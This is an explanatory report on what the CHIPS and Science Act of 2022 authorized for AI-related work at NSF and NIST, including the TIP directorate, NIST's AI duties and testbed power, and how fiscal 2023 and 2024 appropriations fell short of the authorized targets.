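# The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and federal AI research: what Congress authorized for NSF and NIST, and what it funded

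## How two House science bills became part of the CHIPS and Science Act, 2020 to 2022

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act into law on 9 August 2022. One part subsidizes semiconductors, the chips that run computers. Another part sets policy and five-year budget targets for federal civilian science agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the Act's provisions on artificial intelligence are in that second part.

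The Act provided money only for its chip part. *Congressional Update* (2022), which the government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates wrote the day after the final vote, put the total at about $54 billion, nearly all of it for semiconductors. The science part authorized roughly $159 billion over five years for NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy, according to the firm's figures, but the Act provided none of that money. NSF's only immediate funding from the Act was $200 million to train semiconductor workers.

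### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and may specify a sum for it. An appropriation is a law, usually annual, that provides money an agency may spend. Congress assigns them to different committees. For NSF and NIST, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) writes the House authorizations, and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation led the Senate's work on the 2021 legislation. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee handles the money and can recommend all, part or none of the authorized sum.

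Ambrose (2021), in *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill*, called the authorized sums "non-binding targets". A member of Congress can therefore vote to double an agency's budget in an authorization without Congress having to fund the increase that year. This makes large authorizations fairly easy to agree on, and the billions in the bills below are targets of this kind.

### The two agencies and the AI law of 2020

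NSF is an independent agency, founded in 1950, that makes grants for research and education. According to the House Science Committee's report on its NSF bill, *National Science Foundation for the Future Act* (2021), the agency provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. In computer science, its share is more than half.

NIST is a laboratory inside the Department of Commerce. It works out how to measure things reliably and helps industry agree on technical standards, most of which companies adopt by choice. It also funds some outside programs, mainly in manufacturing, but it does its AI work in-house.

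Congress had already given NIST a mission in AI through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed as one division of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021. (A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.) The mission centered on measurement and standards for "trustworthy" systems, the statutes' term for AI with properties such as safety, security, reliability, explainability and freedom from harmful bias. The Act also ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The House Science Committee therefore only needed to extend NIST's existing role in AI.

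### The Senate moves first

The push for a big science law began in the Senate, and AI was part of it from the start. In late 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and suggested turning NSF into a "National Science and Technology Foundation". The commission proposed a National Technology Foundation. In May 2020 Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act, which proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at NSF. Directorates are the large divisions through which NSF makes grants. NSF's whole budget at the time was under $9 billion a year. Ambrose found it "opaque" how the two senators had settled on NSF as the agency to do this work.

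They tried again in April 2021, and the Senate Commerce Committee cut the NSF directorate's authorization from $100 billion to $29 billion. It moved $17 billion of the difference to the Department of Energy for related work at the national laboratories. Young accused the laboratories' advocates of parochialism and vowed to restore the NSF money on the Senate floor, but he later relented. Schumer then merged the bill with legislation from five other committees, including $52 billion in appropriations for semiconductors. The Senate passed the resulting 2,376-page US Innovation and Competition Act (USICA) on 8 June 2021 by 68 votes to 32.

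### The House bills

The House Science Committee had meanwhile written its own bill. Its Democratic chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, introduced the NSF for the Future Act (H.R. 2225) on 26 March 2021 with Haley Stevens and Michael Waltz, the leaders of the research subcommittee.

They argued for it mostly by pointing to NSF's existing work. According to the House Science Committee, NSF's funding had been flat in constant dollars for a decade. The agency could fund fewer than one in four proposals and was turning away $3 billion in top-rated applications, while the United States was losing its lead over other countries. The bill would have roughly doubled NSF's annual budget by fiscal year 2026. When the committee met to amend the bill on 15 June, Zoe Lofgren of California won an amendment that raised the five-year total to $78 billion.

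The House passed the bill on 28 June by 345 to 67. Every voting Democrat and two-thirds of the voting Republicans voted for it, according to the Population Association of America's *House Approves NSF Reauthorization Bill* (2021).

Little in the bill was specifically about AI. It ordered a study of US universities' capacity for AI research. It also required applicants in every field to include an ethics statement in their proposals.

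The same four sponsors then introduced the NIST for the Future Act (H.R. 4609) on 21 July 2021. The House Science Committee's report on the bill, *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (2022), described an agency whose duties had grown much faster than its budget. About 60 percent of NIST's facilities were in poor to critical condition. The committee also objected that Congress and the White House kept giving NIST's information technology laboratory more work at short notice and without adequate resources. To address this, the bill proposed a higher authorization for NIST, but it also added many more duties.

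Section 213 of the bill dealt with AI. It required NIST's director to go on carrying out the 2020 Act, and named five ways of doing so:

- expanding NIST's scientific staff and research infrastructure
- supporting measurement research for chips and hardware designed for AI
- supporting technical standards and guidelines that promote safe and trustworthy AI
- creating a framework for managing AI risks
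- publishing cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices for AI

The fourth item repeated an order from the 2020 Act. The newest element came from Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, whose amendment the committee accepted by voice vote on 27 July. It allowed NIST to set up virtual testbeds to look for weaknesses in AI systems that might lead to "failure, malfunction, or attacks". Testbeds are controlled settings in which people try out a technology and study its failures. They were optional, since the director "may" establish them but "shall" do the five things above.

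Section 213 also did not specify an amount for AI. NIST would have funded its AI work from its general laboratory account, for which the bill authorized $916 million in fiscal year 2022, rising to $1.2 billion in 2026. Congress had provided $788 million for that account in 2021.

### What the two chambers disagreed about

Both chambers wanted NSF to do more to turn research into usable technology through a new directorate, but they disagreed about what should guide the directorate's work.

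The Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021) calls the Senate's version the Directorate for Technology and Innovation. The directorate would have worked on ten listed technologies, including AI, and funded university technology centers and testbeds in those fields. Its purpose was to keep the United States ahead of China. Just before the final vote, Schumer told the Senate that whoever harnessed technologies like AI and quantum computing would shape the world in their own image.

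The House called its version the Directorate for Science and Engineering Solutions and did not give it a list of technologies. NSF's director would choose up to five focus areas after considering six societal challenges: climate change and sustainability, competitiveness and jobs in critical technologies, cybersecurity, national security, STEM education and the workforce, and inequality. AI could have fit under several of these, but the bill did not guarantee that it would be a focus area.

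The House text also protected funding for the rest of NSF. The new directorate could transfer money to other parts of the agency but could not receive money from them. It could receive an appropriation in a given year only if Congress funded it by name and gave the rest of NSF more than its 2021 budget, adjusted for inflation. (Appropriators could probably have bypassed this condition, since a later law can override an earlier one.) After six years, the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, would assess the directorate's effect on the agency's main scientific mission and recommend whether to keep the directorate.

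Johnson said the Senate was imposing "a new, ill-fitting mission on NSF". She had written that competition with China was a rallying cry for politicians but did not inspire students and scholars. At the June markup, she warned against "trying to copy the efforts of our emerging competitors", according to AAMC's *House Committee Approves Alternative Proposal* (2021). One of her staff told Ambrose that the senators had seen a gap in technology development, did not know how to fill it, and were using NSF as a vehicle. Lucas thought the Senate's plan for growing NSF was unsustainable.

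China concerned the House as well as the Senate. The House Science Committee Republicans' *NSF for the Future Fact Sheet* opened with the Chinese leadership's plans to overtake the United States in AI and other technologies, and presented more basic research as the answer. The bill's supporters and the Senate disagreed about method at least as much as about motive. The House had already compromised somewhat at the June markup, when the committee adopted an amendment from Johnson that added "technology research institutes" to the bill, modeled on centers that Congress had created for quantum science and AI.

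The House and Senate had less to argue about on NIST, because the Senate bill did not reauthorize the agency or expand its research. Section 213 had no Senate counterpart.

### From two packages to one law

To negotiate with the Senate, the House needed a package of comparable size. It combined the NSF bill, the NIST bill and a companion bill for the Department of Energy with semiconductor funding and many other provisions in the America COMPETES Act of 2022, which it passed on 4 February 2022. The Science Committee did not file its formal report on the NIST bill until two weeks later.

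AIP's *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022) recounts that NSF set up a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) early in 2022, with approval from congressional appropriators. The House and Senate were still arguing over the purpose of such a directorate.

In March the Senate replaced the text of the House package with its own, which set up a formal conference between the chambers. The talks stalled, and Lewis-Burke Associates blamed disagreements over trade and other contentious provisions, not science. In July the negotiators gave up on merging the two packages in full. They dropped the provisions on trade, immigration, foreign relations and several other subjects, and kept the chip funding and the great majority of the science provisions from both sides.

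For NSF, this meant combining the two approaches. TIP received the Senate's ten technologies, with AI listed first, and five challenges adapted from the House's. NIST's new AI duties came from the NIST bill, which was part of the House package.

The Senate passed the compromise on 27 July by 64 to 33, and the House on 28 July by 243 to 187, with one member voting present. Seventeen Republican senators and 24 House Republicans voted for it. The House had passed the NSF bill on its own a year earlier by a much wider margin.

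### How much the technology directorate lost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more money for NSF's TIP directorate, has since argued that these negotiations reduced the directorate's share of funding. According to ITIF's *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive*, the Endless Frontier Act would have given the directorate about two-thirds of the new funding, while the final Act gave it only one-fourth of NSF's authorization. ITIF attributes the reduction to "intense university lobbying" for money without conditions.

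The two-thirds and one-fourth figures are not directly comparable because they have different bases. The first is a share of new money, and the second is a share of NSF's entire five-year authorization, including what the agency would have needed to maintain its existing level of activity. ITIF also counts $20 billion for TIP, while AIP gives $16.3 billion.

The table shows all three versions on both bases. "New money" means the five-year authorization minus five times the annual budget at the time. That budget was nearly $8.5 billion for the two bills, according to AERA's *House Science Committee Leaders Introduce Bipartisan NSF Reauthorization Bill* (2021), and $8.8 billion for the final Act.

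| Version | New directorate, five years | All of NSF, five years | Share of the whole | Share of new money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate bill, June 2021 | $29 billion | $81 billion | 36% | 75% |
| House bill, June 2021 | $13.25 billion | $78 billion | 17% | 37% |
| Final Act, 2022 | $16.3 billion | $81 billion | 20% | 44% |

ITIF is right that the TIP directorate's share fell from the Senate bill, by a little over 40 percent on either basis. But TIP still had 44 percent of the new money, not a quarter, and did somewhat better than the House had proposed. Using ITIF's own $20 billion figure, TIP's share of the new money would be about 54 percent.

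The lobbying claim is harder to assess because ITIF gives no source for it. AIP's account of the negotiations attributes the outcome to the House's wish to protect fundamental research and does not mention university lobbying. A Senate committee made the largest cut, from $100 billion to $29 billion, and the lobby Young complained about in that case was the one for the Energy Department's laboratories.

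Still, Ambrose reported in 2021 that few scientific societies had endorsed the Endless Frontier concept while many backed the House bill, and Johnson's staff said that research groups had voiced concerns publicly and privately. This makes it plausible that these groups had some influence, but it does not show that the House, whose committee leaders in both parties already disliked the Senate's plan, would have settled for a different number without them.

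## What the 2022 law told NSF and NIST to do about AI

The AI section of the House's NIST bill became law with little change as section 10232 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–167* (2022), the official text of the CHIPS and Science Act. The section's first part contains the five duties for NIST's director, and its second contains the testbed power.

The two parts are in different titles of the U.S. Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject. The duties are in Title 42, *The Public Health and Welfare*, at section 18937. The testbed power is in Title 15, *Commerce and Trade*, at section 278h-1, which also contains the AI mission that Congress gave NIST in the 2020 law.

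### NIST's five duties

Two of the five duties repeat the 2020 law, one turns an option from that law into an obligation, and the other two are at least partly new.

The first duty is to expand NIST's capabilities, including its scientific staff and research infrastructure. Section 278h-1 has no equivalent. This duty depends on funding more than the others, but Congress did not specify how many people NIST should hire or what it should build.

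The second is to support measurement research for chips and hardware designed for AI. The 2020 law allowed this in nearly the same words, using "may", and Congress made it mandatory for the director in 2022.

The third duty, supporting technical standards and guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI, was already mandatory. The 2022 text added the word "safe" and examples of what the standards could do, such as improve accuracy, explainability, privacy and robustness, and reduce harmful bias. Nearly all of these examples also appear somewhere in the 2020 law.

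The fourth duty is to develop the risk framework that the 2020 law had already ordered. That law gave NIST until 1 January 2023 to develop it with industry and other agencies, and listed what it should contain, including common definitions, case studies and methods for assessing whether a system is trustworthy. The 2022 law repeats the order in a single line with no deadline. NIST was well into the work when that law passed, and published the framework in January 2023.

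The fifth is to develop and publish cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices for AI. The 2020 law allowed NIST to support research and voluntary standards on the security of AI systems and their training data, but the 2022 law required it to produce tools.

### What "shall" and "may" commit NIST to

The five activities follow a "shall", which in a statute normally creates a legal duty, so NIST's director cannot simply drop them.

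Section 10232 sets no deadline, minimum level of effort or requirement to report to Congress. The section before it, by contrast, gives NIST 30 months to send Congress a plan for the future of its neutron research center after the current reactor closes. The director could probably comply with section 10232 by keeping a small AI program running in each of the five areas. NIST's duties under the section also do not allow it to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

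The testbed provision is weaker still, because NIST can comply without building any. If it builds them, it is supposed to coordinate with other agencies, companies and universities. The 2020 law already allowed NIST to support research on how AI systems withstand unexpected inputs and attacks, so the new subsection arguably just made one way of doing that explicit.

These provisions bind NIST, not the companies that build AI. Under the U.S. Code, the risk framework is voluntary, and NIST may not use it to require particular technology products. Neither section 278h-1 nor section 10232 lets NIST make a company follow an AI standard or submit a system for testing. Section 10246 of the Act does let the Secretary of Commerce make NIST's information security standards compulsory for federal information systems, but Congress gave no similar power over private AI developers.

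### Other NIST provisions that affect AI

Four other sections of the Act add to NIST's AI work, although only one of them mentions AI by name.

Section 10224, on software security, requires NIST to research and test cyber defenses that use AI. This includes producing data sets to train such defenses and comparing how well different network designs protect against attacks. Section 10232, by contrast, is partly about protecting AI systems themselves.

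Section 10226 contains the most concrete testing duty in the NIST part of the Act. It covers biometric identification, including facial recognition, which today relies heavily on machine learning. NIST must run a voluntary testing program for vendors and regularly measure their products' accuracy, effectiveness and bias. It must also publish the findings for a general audience and give priority to technology from companies headquartered in the United States. The law requires this testing, but only permits NIST to build testbeds for AI in general.

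Section 10244 allows NIST to appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional experts outside the usual civil service rules, with pay up to the Vice President's salary. The authority covers all of NIST's fields and expires on 9 August 2027. Fifteen is a small number for an agency that works in so many fields, but the higher pay could help NIST hire AI experts, whom companies also compete hard to recruit.

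Section 10245 makes NIST responsible for coordinating federal agencies' work on international technical standards. It also orders a five-year pilot program of grants to help small businesses, universities and nonprofits take part in standards organizations. The grants can pay for travel, training and membership fees. Congress called voluntary standards from an industry-led process the "cornerstone" of the American system, and the AI provisions take a similar voluntary approach.

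### TIP's place in the law

NSF opened TIP, its technology directorate, in March 2022 with a budget of $450 million for that fiscal year. According to AIP, most of this went to programs moved from other parts of NSF, including the Convergence Accelerator, small-business research grants and I-Corps, which trains researchers in entrepreneurship.

The Act then established the directorate by statute, in sections 10381 to 10399A. NSF can no longer abolish TIP on its own authority.

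The Act gives TIP three purposes. The first is to support "use-inspired and translational" research and speed up the use of federally funded research. Translational research carries findings from the laboratory toward a product or service. Use-inspired research addresses a practical problem but also adds new knowledge, rather than just applying known techniques. NSF's call for proposals for its AI research institutes, quoted by AIP, draws this distinction between "use-inspired" and "applied" work. The second purpose is to make the United States more competitive by accelerating key technologies, and the third is to train more Americans to work in them.

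NSF's director must pursue these purposes for TIP "subject to the availability of appropriated funds". In practice, NIST's duties also depend on appropriations.

The House bill would have protected the rest of NSF by banning transfers into the new directorate and placing a condition on that directorate's appropriation. Neither protection appears in the Act's sections on TIP or in its authorization of NSF's funds. Appropriators can therefore increase TIP's budget while keeping the other directorates' budgets flat, without overriding any condition in these sections.

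### The focus areas

Section 10387 lists the five challenges and ten technologies that came out of the negotiations, to guide TIP's work. The Act allows no more than five challenges and ten technologies on the lists. It calls the technologies "key technology focus areas". The first is "Artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances", followed by advanced computing and semiconductors, quantum information science, robotics and six others.

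AI's place at the top of the list gives it no legal priority, because the Act does not rank the areas or divide money among them. TIP can also make limited investments outside the lists. The director must review the technology list every year, with advice from industry, the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI, and can add or remove areas. The director could remove AI without a new law, but would have to explain the choice to Congress. Removal seems very unlikely, and several other areas, such as computing hardware and robotics, overlap with AI anyway.

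By 9 August 2027 NSF must also hire the National Academies, a private nonprofit body that advises the government on science, to review how NSF chooses the areas on the lists and whether they are still relevant. The review must also compare the positions of the United States, its allies and China in these technologies.

### What TIP can fund

The largest programs in the TIP sections are Regional Innovation Engines and Translation Accelerators, for which the Act authorizes a combined $6.5 billion over five years.

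An Engine is a coalition of universities, companies, nonprofits and other partners that tries to build a region's economy around research. Each must work on at least one key technology focus area and include at least one institution of a listed type, such as a community college or historically Black college. Awards last five years, and NSF can renew them. A Translation Accelerator is a partnership for developing and commercializing technology, without the regional aim. At least a quarter of its funding must come from outside the federal government. AI is an eligible subject for both programs, but the Act does not require NSF to fund any Engine or Accelerator in AI.

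Section 10390 requires NSF to start a program that funds test beds at universities and nonprofits, in coordination with NIST and the Department of Energy. Applicants must explain how their test bed will help make technologies commercially viable, encourage new businesses and support well-paid domestic jobs. By contrast, NIST's AI test beds, which are for studying failures and attacks, are optional under the Act.

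The Act also authorizes TIP to make its own research and development awards and to offer grants that help universities commercialize their research, fellowships for scientists who want to become entrepreneurs, and scholarships in the focus areas.

NSF has more freedom in running these programs than it usually has with research grants. It can use contracts, cash prizes and "other transactions", which are agreements outside the ordinary rules for grants and procurement. For the research and development awards, NSF can:

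- set goals and deadlines, and stop funding projects that miss them
- let its own staff choose the winners instead of relying on outside peer reviewers
- pay for-profit companies as well as universities

The Act also lets NSF hire up to 140 experts under two special authorities, compared with NIST's 15. Because AI changes quickly and ordinary peer review is slow, these powers could matter as much as the list of focus areas. They also give program staff more discretion, and Congress asked NSF to report within two years on how the alternative selection methods compare with peer review.

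### Ethics, planning and evaluation

Several provisions require NSF to consider the risks of what TIP funds. Section 10398 requires the director to consult experts on the social side of technology and seek public input, so that ethical, legal and societal considerations affect TIP's priorities and awards. Both steps are required only "as appropriate", which gives the director considerable discretion. The requirement is stricter for research and development awards, where NSF must consider the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of each project when it selects recipients.

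TIP must also work with NSF's other directorates on research questions that include the safety, security and social consequences of technologies in the focus areas. This requirement gives NSF a clear legal basis for funding AI safety research through TIP but does not set an amount.

The Act gave NSF one year to send Congress a roadmap for TIP's investments over the following three years. NSF must also report annually on the projects it supports and submit a five-year strategic vision every three years.

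Once TIP has operated for six years (March 2028, counting from March 2022), NSF must ask the National Academies for an independent evaluation of whether it is achieving its purposes and how it has affected NSF's main scientific mission. Congress softened the House's version of this requirement, so the National Academies will recommend how much money TIP should get rather than whether it should continue.

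### AI provisions elsewhere at NSF

The Act's only substantial new AI program outside TIP is optional. Section 10313 gave NSF a year to report on whether governments need more AI professionals and whether scholarships could supply them. After submitting the report, NSF "is authorized to establish" an AI scholarship-for-service program.

Under the Act, a scholarship would cover tuition and fees for up to three years and provide a stipend. Students would also take training in technology ethics. In return, they would work on AI for a federal, state, local or tribal government for as long as the scholarship had lasted. Federal agencies could hire graduates without the usual competition. Students who broke the agreement would have to repay some or all of the money.

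But Congress authorized no specific sum for it. The Act does authorize specific sums for CyberCorps, the existing scholarship program for cybersecurity students, starting at $70 million in fiscal year 2023 and rising to $90 million in 2027.

Section 10343 gave NSF until August 2024 to revise its proposal instructions in all fields so that applicants discuss ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". Applicants can describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. NSF must weigh these considerations when it reviews proposals, but its director decides how much they count toward an award. This is weaker than the House bill's requirement, which had no such exception. Section 10343 could still affect AI research more than most fields, because its potential harms are often easier to foresee than those of a field like pure mathematics.

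Section 10360 kept the House's study of universities' capacity for AI research and required it to be published by August 2023. The study had to identify which universities produce significant AI research and what makes that possible, including computing power, data, faculty and industry partners. It also had to suggest how other universities could catch up. This was a one-time study, and Congress did not commit to acting on the results.

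### The authorized sums

The table shows what Congress authorized for each year, in millions of dollars. NSF's total includes TIP's money, and NIST's total includes its laboratory account, which pays for measurement research, including AI work. The figures in the last column come from the 2020 law.

| Fiscal year | NSF | TIP | NIST | NIST laboratory account | NIST's AI work (2020 law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
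| 2023 | 11,897 | 1,500 | 1,551 | 979 | 77 |
| 2024 | 15,647 | 3,350 | 1,652 | 1,048 | 85 |
| 2025 | 16,707 | 3,550 | 2,040 | 1,121 | 94 |
| 2026 | 17,832 | 3,800 | 2,158 | 1,199 | none |
| 2027 | 18,919 | 4,100 | 2,283 | 1,283 | none |
| Total | 81,003 | 16,300 | 9,685 | 5,630 | 256 |

Sources disagree on how much the Act authorizes for the TIP directorate. It authorizes $16.3 billion for TIP by name, plus $4 billion for scholarships and fellowships that NSF must run through TIP but that the Act lists under STEM education. ITIF's figure of $20 billion probably includes both amounts, which total $20.3 billion.

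NSF's target rises by almost a third in the second year, when the target for TIP more than doubles. The target for NIST's laboratory account rises by 7 percent each year. The big increase in NIST's total target in 2025 is mostly for manufacturing programs, which do little for its AI work.

Neither authorization section reserves any money for AI. Section 10211, for NIST, sets aside sums for building repairs, manufacturing programs and a supply-chain database, which gets $31 million in the first year. Section 10303, for NSF, sets aside sums for teacher scholarships, graduate fellowships and mid-scale research facilities. The TIP sections divide about $10.7 billion of the directorate's $16.3 billion by program, but not by technology, so NSF and the appropriators can decide how much of it goes to AI.

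The table's last column shows the only sums specifically for AI at NIST. The 2020 law authorized $64 million for fiscal year 2021 and raised the figure by about 10 percent a year, to $93.7 million in 2025. In 2022 Congress added the testbed power to the same section of law, so the authorization covered testbeds too, but it did not increase the sums or add any years. In August 2025, weeks before fiscal year 2026 began, the U.S. Code still listed no sums for years after 2025.

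NIST's AI duties continue even though the authorized sums have expired, and Congress can appropriate money for them without a separate authorization. But since fiscal year 2026, NIST's AI work has had no separate funding target and has shared the laboratory account's general target with the rest of the agency's measurement research.

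## The first two budgets, fiscal years 2023 and 2024

Congress missed the Act's targets in the first budget. The Act had authorized $22.4 billion for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science in fiscal year 2023. The omnibus, a single large law containing that year's appropriations, passed in December 2022 and provided $19.6 billion. That was $2.7 billion, or 12 percent, below the authorized amount, according to the *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit that wants Congress to meet the targets. NSF accounted for about $2 billion of the gap and received 17 percent less than its authorization.

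### How earmarks hid NIST's shortfall

Without earmarks, NIST had about $1.26 billion, which was $292 million, or 19 percent, less than the Act had authorized. Earmarks are sums that Congress directs to named local projects, and the agency cannot use them for its general program. They came to $395 million, mostly for construction, and made NIST seem to be the exception by raising its total to $103 million above its authorization.

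The federation's total seems to leave out $40 million that NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) lists for the laboratory account. This was a supplemental appropriation, which adds to an agency's regular annual appropriation and need not recur. Counting it reduces the shortfall to about $252 million, or 16 percent.

NIST has this problem more than most agencies. Congress has put many of the science-related earmarks in NIST's budget since it resumed earmarking in 2021 (Ambrose, 2024, *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget*).

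### NSF's one-time billion

NSF's budget grew by 12 percent in fiscal year 2023, and the whole increase came from about $1 billion in supplemental money. Congress called this a down payment on the Act. But NSF's *Summary of FY 2025 Budgetary Resources by Account* lists only $335 million of it for carrying out the Act: $210 million for research and $125 million for education. The other $700 million supported NSF's ordinary budget.

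According to *NSF Details Plans to Spend $1 Billion Budget Increase* (Ambrose, 2023), about half of the increase went to TIP. This more than doubled the directorate's budget to an estimated $880 million, still $620 million below its target.

The older directorates got much less. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate grew by 4 percent. Edward Thomas Jr., a physicist on its advisory committee, told NSF officials that with inflation at 7 to 9 percent it "feels like you're going backwards". NSF's budget director replied that some of TIP's money would pay for basic research in the other directorates. The House bill's funding conditions, which the final Act left out, were meant to prevent this kind of strain on the older directorates.

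NSF hoped that Congress would treat the supplement as part of its normal budget the following year, but Congress did not. Ambrose (2024), in *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, calls the supplement "a maneuver to evade budget limits negotiated for that year". In the spring of 2023, the Republican-controlled House agreed to raise the federal debt limit in exchange for new caps on spending. The deal, which became the Fiscal Responsibility Act plus a verbal side agreement, kept non-defense spending roughly flat in fiscal year 2024 and allowed 1 percent growth in 2025.

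The Senate's spending bill for fiscal year 2024 still included $420 million in emergency money for NSF (AAU, *FY24 NSF Funding Table*, 2024), but Congress did not keep that money in the final law.

### The cuts of fiscal year 2024

Congress finished the 2024 appropriations for NSF and NIST in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. NSF's budget fell by 8 percent to $9.06 billion. The loss of the one-time supplement accounts for the entire cut, and without the supplement in the 2023 figure, the budget rose by 2.5 percent. NSF's authorization had jumped to $15.6 billion, and the gap between its authorization and its budget more than tripled.

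TIP's budget fell to $618 million, according to *Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request. The same chapter of the 2025 request, *Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships (TIP)*, lists $664 million in base funding for 2023 plus the $210 million supplement, for a total of $874 million, slightly below the early estimate. The loss of the supplement accounts for about four-fifths of the cut.

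NIST's budget without earmarks fell to $1.16 billion. Earmarks also made the total for its laboratory account misleading, as they had for the whole agency in 2023. The account rose to $1.08 billion, $32 million above its authorization, but earmarks within it grew from about $63 million to $223 million. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $890 million to $857 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting head of NIST's program coordination office.

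In FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, a Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee called this the first cut ever to the account's program money. A Senate Republican aide responded that the account had received a large increase in 2023 and was still above its 2022 level.

The table compares the two years, in millions of dollars. It includes supplemental money and excludes NIST's earmarks.

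| | Authorized, 2023 | Provided, 2023 | Shortfall, 2023 | Authorized, 2024 | Provided, 2024 | Shortfall, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF | 11,897 | 9,874 | 17% | 15,647 | 9,060 | 42% |
| TIP | 1,500 | 874 | 42% | 3,350 | 618 | 82% |
| NIST | 1,551 | 1,299 | 16% | 1,652 | 1,157 | 30% |
| NIST laboratory account | 979 | 931 | 5% | 1,048 | 857 | 18% |

The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* put the combined fiscal year 2024 gap for NSF, NIST and the Office of Science at over $8 billion. Adding the $2.7 billion gap from 2023 brings the two-year total to about $10.8 billion, with NIST's earmarks counted as funding.

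TIP received about $1.5 billion in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or 31 percent of the $4.85 billion authorized for those two years. ITIF writes that lawmakers have appropriated "just $410 million" for TIP, but this counts only supplemental money, probably the $210 million from 2023 plus the $200 million that the Act itself provided for training semiconductor workers, a program that TIP leads. ITIF also gives a total of $2.1 billion, which is larger because NSF funds TIP mainly from its research account, which Congress appropriates as a lump sum for NSF to divide. That total probably includes fiscal year 2025, since it exceeds what TIP received in the first two years. The 31 percent is a fairer measure of the shortfall than ITIF's $410 million because the authorization covers all of TIP's funding.

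### Caps, earmarks and blame

The members of Congress who had written the Act disagreed about who was responsible for the low funding. Frank Lucas, who by then chaired the House Science Committee, told FedScoop he was "disappointed in these funding levels" but that the fiscal environment forced difficult decisions. He called the spending law a bipartisan agreement. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Republicans of handing America's competitive edge to China, and Haley Stevens blamed the losses "solely" on Republicans.

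House Republicans demanded the caps in exchange for raising the debt limit, so the Democrats' argument had some merit. With total spending nearly flat, an increase for NSF would have had to come out of another program's budget, and science often didn't get the money.

But the caps can't explain most of the gap. President Biden's budget request for 2024, released in March 2023 before the debt-limit deal, was already $5.1 billion below the Act's targets for the three agencies, more than 60 percent of the eventual shortfall. NSF accounted for most of the $5.1 billion, while the request for NIST was only $20 million short.

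Congress also put $303 million of earmarks in NIST's budget, which the caps did not require. Senators accounted for $218 million of them, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). Senate aides told Axios that the projects included research centers and new equipment for universities. Some of these projects may well be worthwhile, but they don't help NIST carry out its own duties.

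Congress had set ambitious funding targets for the same three agencies before, in the America COMPETES Acts. A debt-limit fight in 2011 led to a decade of spending caps, which ended those plans too.

### What NSF did with less

The Act required a roadmap for TIP by August 2023, and NSF announced it about a year late. In the *TIP Roadmap*, NSF kept all ten key technology focus areas but chose four for targeted investment over the next three years: AI, biotechnology, advanced communications, and data storage and cybersecurity. It said "current budget levels" prevented TIP from making significant progress in all ten at once.

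To choose the four, NSF worked with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. They assessed the risks to the United States in each technology over five years, looking at nine factors such as market size, workforce, supply chains and national security. NSF then considered where TIP's kind of funding could help and what other agencies were already paying for. It also considered the large sums that semiconductors and clean energy were getting from other laws and other parts of the Act, which probably helps explain why neither field made the list.

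Claude Barfield of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought NSF was risking Congress's anger. In *The National Science Foundation* (2024), he called NSF's choice a "substantial revision" of Congress's priorities and doubted that any government agency knew enough about future markets to make it well. The first criticism seems overstated, because the Act does not divide money among the ten areas and many TIP programs still accept proposals in all of them. The second is more serious, although Congress had asked NSF to make judgments of this kind.

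The roadmap's possible AI investments include training data for specific fields, methods for building safety and transparency into AI systems, and testbeds where researchers can try out AI in realistic conditions and evaluate its safety. TIP's base plan for 2023 included $78 million for AI, or about 12 percent of its base funding, though this amount overlaps with other categories such as advanced manufacturing.

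TIP's largest new program was the Regional Innovation Engines. NSF had launched it in May 2022, three months before the Act authorized it, and used supplemental money from 2023 to pay for the first awards. In January 2024 it chose ten Engines and committed $15 million to each over two years. States, companies and philanthropies pledged more than twice as much in total. (NSF later counted nine Engines and $135 million.)

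These are only loosely AI awards. ITIF's examples are projects on semiconductors in Florida, energy in Louisiana and regenerative medicine in North Carolina.

Each Engine could receive up to $160 million over ten years. If all ten had received the maximum, NSF would have needed about $180 million a year for the remaining eight years, equal to nearly 30 percent of TIP's 2024 budget.

NSF made its main AI research awards through a different program, the National AI Research Institutes. NSF, other agencies and outside partners have funded 25 university-based institutes through the program. NSF spent $64 million on them in 2023 and $52 million in 2024, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. Congress provided for these institutes in the 2020 AI law, so they would have existed without the CHIPS and Science Act.

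### NIST's framework and the AI Safety Institute

NIST's best-known AI work in these years, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, also originated outside the 2022 Act, since Congress had first ordered it in the 2020 law. The framework groups the tasks of organizations that build or use AI under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its cost is hard to isolate, because neither law set a sum for it and NIST funds its AI work from the same laboratory account as its other research.

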